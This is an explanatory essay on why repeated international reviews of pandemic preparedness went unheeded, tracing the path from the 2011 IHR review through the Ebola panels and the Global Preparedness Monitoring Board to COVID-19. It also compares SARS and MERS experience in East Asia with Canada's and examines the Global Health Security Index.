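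Swine flu was the first test of the new International Health Regulations. Harvey Fineberg's committee reviewed both the treaty and WHO's handling of the pandemic. It reported to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). The committee found the world ill prepared for severe influenza or any similarly global and lasting health emergency. A draft of the report warned that tens of millions of people could die in a severe influenza outbreak, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The committee recommended an emergency fund, a larger reserve of health workers to send to outbreaks, and better evidence for decisions on travel and trade.

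The report was poorly timed because it came soon after the swine flu vaccine surplus and the Council of Europe's attack on WHO. Many states missed the 2012 deadline for core capacities and asked for two more years, and many of those then asked for another two. The Assembly did not create the emergency fund until May 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 10,000 people in West Africa.

### Three panels on Ebola

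WHO declared the Ebola epidemic an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. Several panels then examined what had gone wrong. WHO's interim assessment panel, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, reported in July 2015. An academic panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published its findings in *The Lancet* that November. In early 2016, a UN high-level panel led by Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, wrote that governments widely underestimated the risk of major health crises and that future epidemics could be far worse than Ebola in West Africa.

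The panels agreed on most of the problems. WHO wrote good technical guidance but managed emergencies badly, and it had too little unrestricted funding. Many countries had not built the capacities they had promised, and states that reported an outbreak could expect others to cut off travel and trade. The panels differed mainly on how high in the international system reforms should reach. The table draws on *Building on the Past* (2021), a background paper by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that compares these and other reviews.

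| Recommendation | Who made it | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger emergency arm inside WHO | All three panels | WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016 |
| A fund for the first days of an outbreak | 2011 review; the UN panel wanted $300 million | In place since 2015, but never reached its $100 million target |
| Outside checks on each country's capacities | Several reviews | Running since 2016, but voluntary |
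| Higher membership dues for WHO | All three panels, by 5% or more | Member states agreed to 3% in 2017 |
| Full compliance with core capacities by 2020 | UN panel | About a third of countries had them in 2018 |
| A level of alarm below a full international emergency | WHO's interim panel | Not done |
| A standing emergency committee, protected from political pressure | Harvard and London School panel | Not done |
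| Rules for sharing viruses other than influenza | UN panel | Not done |
| A council on health crises under the UN General Assembly | UN panel | Replaced by a board of 15 individuals |

According to the secretariat's comparison, the recommendations that governments adopted shared four conditions: a crisis had created momentum, politicians were paying attention, money was available, and nobody had to reopen a difficult negotiation. The last condition explains much of the pattern in the table. WHO could reorganise its own staff and donors could pay into a fund, but adding a new level of alarm required changing a treaty that had taken ten years to revise.

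Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that the interim panel's proposal for a funding plan to help poor countries repeated a call made in 2011. The panel had no better idea of where the money would come from, and the lack of funding had been a problem since states adopted the treaty.

The reforms that were made were useful. By 2019 the emergency fund had let WHO respond quickly to 70 events in 48 countries, and Uganda had found and isolated its first cases when Ebola crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But these reforms suited an outbreak like Ebola, in which a poor country needs outside doctors, laboratories and money. In a pandemic every country needs these at once, and a WHO team cannot replace a national system of testing and tracing.

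### Disease X

Ebola had also shown that scientists could have tested vaccines earlier if somebody had paid for the work before the epidemic. WHO therefore began a research programme, the R&D Blueprint, with a short list of diseases that could cause a major emergency and lacked adequate drugs or vaccines. In February 2018 it revised the list, keeping Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika, MERS and SARS, among others, and adding Disease X to stand for an unknown pathogen. Pandemic influenza was not on the list because WHO had a separate programme for it.

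The entry for an unknown disease on WHO's list had a practical purpose. Researchers can prepare for a virus nobody has found by developing vaccine methods that work for many viruses, so that only the genetic sequence has to change, and by agreeing in advance how to run trials during an outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017 to pay for epidemic vaccines, used the list to choose its projects. In 2018 it funded a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford, whose researchers adapted the same method for COVID-19 in 2020.

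People have argued over whether COVID-19 was Disease X. The virus was new, so it fits the definition. However, it was closely related to the SARS virus, which was on the list by name, and the experts who revised the list had also singled out dangerous coronaviruses other than SARS and MERS as needing more research. COVID-19 was therefore less of a surprise than the label suggests. The Oxford vaccine also owed more to the list's entry for MERS than to its entry for Disease X.

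Disease X was a category for research funders. WHO did not estimate its probability or how many people might fall ill, so health ministries could not use it to decide how many masks or beds to buy.

### *A World at Risk*

The Kikwete panel had wanted the General Assembly to create a council of governments that would keep health crises on political leaders' agendas. The UN secretary-general set up a task force to follow up the panel's report, and in 2017 the task force recommended a temporary, independent reporting body instead. In May 2018 WHO and the World Bank launched the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, and the heads of the two organizations appointed its members.

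The Board had 15 members, who served in a personal capacity. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who had led WHO during SARS, co-chaired it with Elhadj As Sy, the head of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. The others included Anthony Fauci, the director of the US infectious disease institute; George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention; Jeremy Farrar of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity; and the health ministers of Russia and Rwanda. The members were unusually well placed to act on the Board's warnings, and within months Fauci and Gao were at the centre of their countries' responses to COVID-19.

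The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk* on 18 September 2019, about 15 weeks before doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm. The Board warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving, highly lethal respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It said such a pandemic could come from a natural virus, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, and did not limit the threat to influenza.

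The death toll did come from influenza, though. The Board took the 1918 pandemic, which it said had killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population, and asked what a similar one would do today. The obvious calculation gives a much larger number:

- 7.7 billion people × 2.8% ≈ 216 million deaths
- 50 to 80 million deaths ÷ 7.7 billion people ≈ 0.6% to 1.0%

The lower range comes from a 2006 paper in *The Lancet* by Christopher Murray and colleagues. They estimated deaths in 1918 using data from countries with reliable death records, and allowed for lower death rates in richer populations. The Board did not explain this, so its figures for 1918 and for today look inconsistent. It also gave no probability. The death toll of COVID-19 was less than half the bottom of the range, but the Board was much closer than the US National Intelligence Council had been in 2008.

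The Board reviewed earlier panels' recommendations and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their core capacities, but had not monitored whether its members did so. None of the 59 countries with a national action plan for health security had fully funded it. Of the 197 offices responsible for the treaty, 193 sat inside health ministries, although a pandemic would also affect borders, schools and the economy.

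It then set out seven actions, each with at least one indicator of progress due by September 2020. The table gives the main ones.

| Who should act | What the Board wanted | Due by September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Meet treaty duties and set aside money every year | Costed plans, already under way, in every country that had assessed its capacities |
| Countries and regional bodies | Keep the promises they had made at summits | Groups such as the G7 and G20 monitoring their own commitments |
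| All countries | Build strong systems and hold regular exercises | A senior national coordinator in each of the 59 countries with a plan |
| Countries, donors and international institutions | Prepare for a lethal respiratory pandemic | Timelines for a universal influenza vaccine and broad-spectrum antivirals; options for sharing samples and sequences of other viruses |
| The IMF and World Bank | Treat pandemics as an economic risk | Preparedness included in their reviews of countries |
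| Aid donors | Pay more towards poor countries' plans | Higher dues for WHO and $100 million a year for its emergency fund |
| The United Nations | Settle who leads in a crisis | Two exercises across the UN system, one with a deliberately released respiratory pathogen |

This improved on most earlier panels, because outsiders could check many of the items. The deadlines were still too late, since the pandemic had been under way for most of a year when they fell due.

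Governments seem to have received the report politely and done little, and it is hard to find one that changed its plans because of it. But they had only three and a half months to act, which is too short to pass a budget. At the launch in New York, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the most concerning thing was that "this is not a new message" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019). Governments' response to the same advice since 2011 is a better measure of their attitude.

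### Why the panels could not compel anyone

The International Health Regulations are legally binding, but they contain no penalty for a state that ignores them. The main check on core capacities is a yearly report in which each country grades itself. In 2018, 117 of the 182 countries that reported graded themselves at level three or below out of five. In the voluntary evaluations that began after Ebola, outside experts visit and agree scores with the host government. About 100 countries, roughly half the world's total, had invited them by 2019. The scores did not predict well how countries coped with COVID-19.

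WHO could hardly punish states, because it depended on them. Nearly 80% of its budget came from voluntary contributions, and donors had earmarked most of that money for purposes they chose. WHO also could not investigate an outbreak without the country's permission. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020, but the two did not agree on a visit to Wuhan until 15 January, and WHO's first team arrived on 20 January.

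Stronger enforcement could also have backfired. A country that reports an outbreak promptly often loses tourists and exports, which already discourages governments from obeying the treaty. Fines for weak laboratories or late reports might have made them more secretive. The post-Ebola panels therefore mostly looked for ways to reward early reporting and discourage needless travel bans. One commission, convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, suggested that the World Bank and other donors make health funding conditional on taking part in an outside evaluation. That would have put some pressure on countries that borrow from the World Bank, but none on Britain, France or the United States.

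The Board was even weaker, since no treaty backed it. Germany, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the health charity Resolve to Save Lives paid for its secretariat, which WHO hosted. A council of governments would have required its members to answer for their own countries' records, which a board of individuals could not do. Such a council still might not have achieved more, since the G7's members had failed to follow up on their own promises.

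### February 2020

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Liberia's president during the Ebola epidemic, led the review as heads of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), counts at least 11 panels and commissions that had made recommendations in 16 reports since 2009, and concludes that governments never carried out most of the recommendations. In a statement quoted in UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*, the panel described storage rooms in national capitals as "full of reports and reviews of previous health crises".

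Of the 16 reviews on the secretariat's list, 12 came before the pandemic and four date from 2020, after it had begun. About half of the recommendations were so general (such as "strengthen WHO") that nobody could say whether governments had followed them, so the panels share some of the blame for inaction. The broad conclusion still holds, because specific requests, such as a fully financed emergency fund and an intermediate level of alarm, also went unmet.

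The panel also examined the response to a specific, urgent warning about a real virus. WHO alerted all governments to the Wuhan cluster on 5 January 2020. Its emergency committee split on 22 and 23 January over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee advised that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted distancing.

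Most governments did little until March, and the panel called February "a lost month". On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, and many governments then acted. By then, known cases outside China had grown to about 37,000, doubling roughly every five days, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise.

The panel said governments delayed because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The word "pandemic" does not appear in the 2005 Regulations and had no legal effect, yet governments responded more strongly to it than to the formal declaration. Many ministers apparently did not realise that the formal declaration was WHO's highest alert.

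The panel thought WHO had made mistakes too. WHO could have told countries in early January to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise, and the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. But an earlier declaration would have gained eight days, and most governments then wasted more than a month. The panel admitted that it had the benefit of hindsight, but a few governments had begun to act before their first confirmed case, with the same information as everyone else.

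A separate committee, led by Lothar Wieler of the Robert Koch Institute, reviewed the International Health Regulations again in 2021. In WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), its members noted that Fineberg's committee had found the world ill prepared just ten years earlier, and quoted that committee's conclusion.

### The new rules and the unfinished annex

COVID-19 prompted the World Health Assembly to amend the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes came into force for most countries in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO can declare when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. This gives legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which governments had waited for WHO to use in 2020. WHO's interim panel and the Board had instead asked for a lower, earlier level of alarm. The United States rejected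 the amendments.

The Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force, although WHO describes it as legally binding. States cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and 60 states must then ratify it.

The annex concerns what countries receive in return for sharing virus samples. This has been disputed since 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. States settled the dispute for influenza in 2011 with a framework that requires manufacturers using the samples to provide benefits in return. No such arrangement covers other viruses. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating companies would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic and would donate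 at least half of that share.

Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and binding contracts with the users of samples and data. They differ on who would hold the samples and genetic sequences, and on when a company's obligations would begin. More than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft contracts in December 2025 and want the annex to settle standard terms. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that by September 2026 nearly all the regional groups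 that spoke at the talks were stressing the importance of contracts.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a country that shares a virus has little reason to rely on a promise without a contract. But companies can decline to take part if the terms are too demanding, and scientists need sequences within days. Chinese researchers published the COVID-19 genome on 11 January 2020 without waiting for any agreement, and vaccine developers started work almost immediately.

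On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had been WHO's largest donor, so its departure worsened the funding shortage that every panel since 2011 had complained about. It also left the negotiations without the country where many of the largest vaccine companies are based.

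The warnings have continued, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board has published more reports under new chairs since its first five-year term ended. In October 2026 the Independent Panel issued a report on mpox, a known and preventable disease that still caught countries off guard. The report argued that a health emergency is a sign of failure, not the starting point for controlling an outbreak, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026). The same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with three votes against, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. In the July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), governments describe the world as "still insufficiently prepared". Fineberg's committee had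 told them much the same 15 years earlier.

In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board asked member states to work out, by September 2020, options for sharing viruses other than influenza. The ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) ended on 13 November 2026. Member states said again that they meant to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

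## Experience of SARS and MERS in East Asia compared with written warnings

SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and MERS killed dozens in South Korea in 2015. Both epidemics led to laws and organisations that officials used within weeks of the news from Wuhan. Both governments kept COVID-19 deaths very low through 2020 without a national lockdown, and Taiwan did so without being a member of WHO. Many people have concluded that living through an epidemic prepares a country better than written warnings do. But Canada also had a serious SARS outbreak and let much of its preparation lapse, and Australia and New Zealand did well with almost no experience of either disease.

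### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, more than anywhere else outside the Middle East, and officials quarantined nearly 17,000. According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, a few "superspreaders" accounted for 83% of transmissions, 44% of the cases were patients who caught it in hospital, and South Korea lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue.

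Before the MERS outbreak, South Korea had a national plan that described who would do what. Its disease control agency had also created a division for public health crises in 2007, after WHO urged countries to prepare for pandemics. The first weeks of the outbreak still went badly. *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that state auditors found investigators had started late and stopped early, without considering that the disease might spread inside hospitals. The government refused to name the affected hospitals for more than two weeks, so people kept going to them.

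Testing was also slow to expand. The national agency ran every test until 30 May, when 17 regional institutes began testing too. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, but capacity still fell short of what doctors needed.

The government then changed the law and its own organisation, in most cases to fix something that had visibly failed.

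| Failure in 2015 | What changed afterwards | Use in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few laboratories could test for MERS | A procedure for authorising new tests in an emergency within one or two weeks instead of several months | Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 kit on 4 February, 15 days after the first case |
| The government hid the names of hospitals | Article 34-2 of the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act, on disclosing information in an emergency | Officials published where patients had been |
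| Investigators were slow and too few | More investigators, with legal access to phone-location and card-payment records | Tracers could reconstruct patients' movements quickly |
| Infection spread in crowded hospitals | New rules on infection control and emergency rooms, and compensation for hospitals' losses | Hospitals had more isolation rooms and screened patients at the door |
| Nobody watched for outbreaks around the clock | A permanent Emergency Operations Center, which also ran regular simulations | Staff were already following the Wuhan cluster |

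The health ministry also wrote a white paper in 2016, which, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, concluded that contact tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended the outbreak, rather than drugs or vaccines. British officials never finished their own paper on the outbreak. South Korea had documents from before MERS too, but the later ones had more effect because they came from a ministry that had just failed in public and a parliament that was ready to legislate.

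On 17 December 2019, South Korean specialists rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. The country's first COVID-19 case followed on 20 January. A week later, health officials called in about 20 companies and promised quick approval for a test. According to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, the country could soon test more than 20,000 people a day at 633 sites, including drive-through clinics. Hunt (2023), in *First Written Statement of Rt Hon Jeremy Hunt MP*, told the UK's inquiry that South Korea never had more than 40 COVID-19 deaths on any day in 2020.

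South Korea's MERS reforms dealt mainly with spread inside hospitals, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, and parliament had to legislate again for community-wide distancing, support for vulnerable people, larger stockpiles and the protection of human rights. The human rights protections were partly a response to the MERS reforms themselves, because officials at first published so much about patients' movements that neighbours could identify them. South Korea had prepared for its last outbreak, much as Britain had prepared for influenza, but it was fortunate that the next virus was another coronavirus, against which testing and tracing were useful.

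### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan had 346 confirmed cases of SARS and 37 deaths. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* gives 668 likely cases and 181 deaths, an earlier count that included many patients whose infections were never confirmed by a laboratory.

Taiwan had also reorganised its disease control before SARS. In 1999 it passed the Communicable Disease Control Act and merged three bodies into a single agency. In 2003 SARS spread through Heping Hospital in Taipei, and the authorities sealed the building with about a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside. After the epidemic, the legislature amended the act to let the government set up a command centre with authority over other ministries, and in 2004 the government opened a permanent headquarters for it.

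On 31 December 2019, the day China told WHO about the Wuhan cluster, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from the city. They activated the command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*. The centre coordinated supplies across ministries and held daily press conferences.

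In 2003 some infected travellers hid where they had been to avoid quarantine, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*. Taiwan's government addressed this problem in late January 2020 by linking its health insurance database to immigration records, so that a doctor who read a patient's insurance card could see whether the patient had recently been abroad. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* credits this system, along with experience of SARS and public awareness, with delaying the spread of the virus.

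In January 2020, Taiwan's government had about 44 million surgical masks, or 1.9 per person, which was only slightly more per person than France had. It also had 1.9 million N95 respirators. The two governments differed more in what they did next. Taiwan banned mask exports on 24 January, paid for new production lines and rationed masks through pharmacies from 6 February. It could do this because it had mask factories and a command centre with the power to direct them.

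Some experience also remained with individual officials. Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who became Taiwan's health minister during SARS, was its vice-president when COVID-19 arrived. In January 2020, researchers at Johns Hopkins University expected Taiwan's links with mainland China to make it one of the worst-affected places. By 30 November, it had recorded 679 cases and seven deaths.

Taiwan was less prepared for the next stage. When the virus began to spread widely in May 2021, only about 1% of the population had received a vaccine, partly because doses were hard to buy and partly because few people had felt any urgency. More than 800 people had died of COVID-19 by the end of that year.

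### Hong Kong and Singapore

SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong, more than anywhere except mainland China. The government set up a Centre for Health Protection in 2004, and Hunt notes that all hospitals had to keep three months' supply of protective equipment. Hong Kong recorded only about 200 deaths from COVID-19 in the first two years of the pandemic. The Omicron variant then arrived when most of the oldest residents were unvaccinated, and about 9,000 people died in the first half of 2022. SARS had ended without a vaccine, so Hong Kong had not learned from it how to persuade old people to get vaccinated.

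Singapore had 238 cases of SARS and 33 deaths. It opened a 330-bed national centre for infectious diseases in 2019, and its contact tracers followed the first COVID-19 cases closely. But from April 2020 the virus infected tens of thousands of migrant workers in crowded dormitories, which had played no part in the SARS outbreak. Few of the workers died, because most were young.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

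Canada had 251 probable SARS cases and more than 40 deaths, a toll close to Taiwan's. David Naylor, a medical dean, then led an inquiry for the federal government, and Archie Campbell, a judge, led one for Ontario. Canada created a national public health agency in 2004, as Naylor had recommended. Campbell's central advice, published in 2007, was that hospitals should protect their staff without waiting for scientific certainty about how a disease spreads.

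Canada had the experience of SARS and two good reports, but it still let emergency supplies expire over the next 17 years. The province of Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators after SARS and let them expire. Its auditor reported in 2017 that more than 80% of the emergency stockpile was out of date. In 2019 the federal government threw away two million expired N95s when it closed a warehouse in Regina. Canada's international early-warning service for outbreaks also issued no alerts for more than a year from May 2019.

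Taiwan kept up its preparations over the same 17 years, so time alone doesn't explain Canada's lapse. Taiwan had more reminders of the risk than Canada, where Toronto's outbreak looked more like a single piece of bad luck. Taiwanese people travelled constantly to mainland China, where a new strain of avian influenza began infecting people in 2013, and Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO gave its officials a reason to distrust reassurances from abroad.

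Australia had six SARS cases and New Zealand had one. Both countries closed their borders to almost all foreigners by 20 March 2020 and all but eliminated COVID-19 for long periods. Like Britain, New Zealand had only an influenza plan, but the early stages of its plan were called "keep it out" and "stamp it out". British planners had assumed that nobody could do either. New Zealand's officials still had to work out most of their elimination strategy in a few weeks. Even so, the country's plan suggests that a written document can be useful if it includes the right options.

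The table compares estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. The ranks come from the 2019 Global Health Security Index, an assessment of countries' preparedness.

| Place | Cases in its main SARS or MERS outbreak | Rank in 2019 | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 1 | About 180 |
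| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | About 125 |
| Australia | 6 | 4 | Below zero |
| Canada | 251 | 5 | About 60 |
| South Korea | 186 (MERS) | 9 | About 4 |
| Singapore | 238 | 24 | Close to zero |
| New Zealand | 1 | 35 | Close to zero |
| Taiwan | 346 | Not ranked | Close to zero |

Canada's death toll was much lower than those of the United States and Britain, so Canada is a stronger counterexample on preparation than on deaths. Its toll was still far above those of South Korea and Taiwan. About four-fifths of its deaths in the first wave were in care homes, but the SARS inquiries had concentrated on hospitals.

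The period matters because South Korea and Taiwan had most of their COVID-19 deaths in 2022. By then most adults were vaccinated, so people who caught the virus were much less likely to die than in 2020.

### Other explanations

Outside the Middle East, only six places have had more than 100 cases of SARS or MERS: mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea. The five in East and Southeast Asia kept deaths low in 2020, but Canada did not. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of anything else the region has in common. Japan had no outbreak of either disease and also had few excess deaths in 2020.

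Geography is the strongest rival explanation. Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea is practically one because its only land border is with North Korea. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise their study of 189 jurisdictions, in which islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people over 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age, compared with 193 elsewhere. They attribute the gap mainly to border control. But they count the United Kingdom as an island, and it did badly. An island can close its border more easily than France can, but its government still has to decide to do so before the virus is widespread. Experience of SARS may have helped Taiwan decide early, though Australia and New Zealand also did so without that experience.

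Masks are harder to assess because many South Koreans already wore them against air pollution and seasonal dust, while in Hong Kong the habit owed much to SARS. If masks did help, only part of the benefit came from experience of earlier outbreaks.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) found in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* that age explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infections that ended in death. South Korea's population was somewhat younger than Western Europe's, which would have lowered its death toll a little. Japan's population is the oldest in the world, so youth cannot explain the low number of deaths in the region as a whole.

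Chance also played a part. South Korea's first large outbreak, in February 2020, centred on a single church in Daegu, and officials could work from its membership list. In northern Italy the virus had spread for weeks before anyone noticed. New Zealand found its first case only on 28 February, when its officials could already see what was happening in Italy.

Hunt, who was Britain's health secretary during Exercises Alice and Cygnus, thinks Asian countries prepared better for viruses like SARS mainly because they had experienced them. He attributes the West's focus on influenza to "groupthink" among scientists and doctors across Europe and North America, and points out that the recommendations from Cygnus did not mention testing. He has an interest in describing the mistake as widely shared, but the plans of several Western countries support his account. His explanation accounts for border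 closures less well than for testing and tracing, which South Korea and Taiwan had built up after outbreaks and Britain had not.

### The index that ranked the United States first

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, measured how well 195 countries were prepared for outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers scored each country from 0 to 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, and on its health system, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which includes political stability and the quality of government. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the publishers concluded that no country was fully prepared.

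The 2019 Global Health Security Index was based on public information, so a published plan or law could raise a country's score even if nobody had tested it. The United States came first overall despite ranking 175th for access to health care.

Within months, the ranking looked like a poor guide to how countries would fare. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, notes that the American death rate was more than twice the global average, while Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway ranked lower and fared better. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a 2020 study, reports only weak correlations between countries' scores and their deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

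*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in Britain and the larger EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). This was partly because the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55).

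The most prominent negative result is by Bollyky and colleagues, who studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for income, season, altitude and population density, and infection fatality rates for age, income, obesity, smoking and other health risks. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested, including the index and WHO's voluntary evaluations, had a meaningful relationship with either adjusted rate.

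Countries where more people trusted the government, or said that most people could be trusted, had fewer COVID-19 infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government in every country to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. Trust had no clear relationship with the share of infected people who died, as would be expected if trust helps by making people follow advice on avoiding infection.

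This finding does little to explain East Asia's success. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll that the study used, only about a third of people in South Korea and Taiwan said that most people could be trusted, no more than in the United States. The study also left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. It included "previous exposure" to related coronaviruses, but measured this by counting the bat species in each country that carry them, so it did not test whether experience of SARS helped.

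### Why later studies disagreed

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that earlier comparisons had penalised countries for counting their dead properly and for having old populations. Several of the researchers had helped produce the index. They used excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and compared each country's toll with what its age structure would lead one to expect:

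- comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

Countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths per person before the adjustment for age (a correlation of 0.11) and fewer after it (−0.39). With income taken into account, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79.

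*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of the two corrections. It estimates that high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher index score, after adjusting for income.

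| Measure of deaths | 100 days into a country's outbreak | 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 9% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 1% lower |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 16% lower | 10% lower |

Only the 16% figure is clearly distinguishable from zero, and the 10% figure is borderline. Still, the progression is good evidence that the early paradox came largely from bad data. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion by different methods in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

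These corrections cannot by themselves explain the disagreement with Bollyky's team, who had also allowed for under-reporting and age and had used estimates from the same institute, IHME. Those estimates are one remaining issue, because many poor countries do not register most deaths and IHME has to model their tolls from other information. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess deaths estimated by WHO and *The Economist*, they did not find the relationship. They note that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which may be a weakness, but the result is not secure if it depends on the choice of model.

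The other issue is income, because rich countries have higher scores but also better hospitals and more people who can work from home. In 2024 several members of Bollyky's team published a reply arguing that studies of preparedness must account properly for national income. Adjusting for it is difficult because money also pays for laboratories and trained staff. Adjusting too much removes their benefits from the estimate, while adjusting too little attributes other benefits of wealth to preparedness.

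In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the modelling by using 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced or emerging economies alone, the relationship weakened and was mostly no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index mainly reflects how developed a country is. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect easy to miss. The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues also found lower death rates at higher scores in all four of its income groups, though none of those results was conclusive on its own.

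Boyd and colleagues partly reconcile these findings. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and adjusted for income and corruption. Among non-island countries, one with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Among islands, the score made no difference. Small island states often have low scores and had few deaths, so including them hides the relationship in other countries. That relationship is an average, and the United States, which had the highest score and a high death toll, is a large exception to it.

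*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* argues that deaths are a poor test of preparedness scores because the producers meant the scores to reveal gaps that a government could fill. Bollyky and colleagues also accept that this was the purpose. This is a fair defence of the index as a checklist, but politicians also used the ranking as reassurance. In 2023, Hunt still cited it as evidence that people outside Britain had also thought well of the country's preparations.

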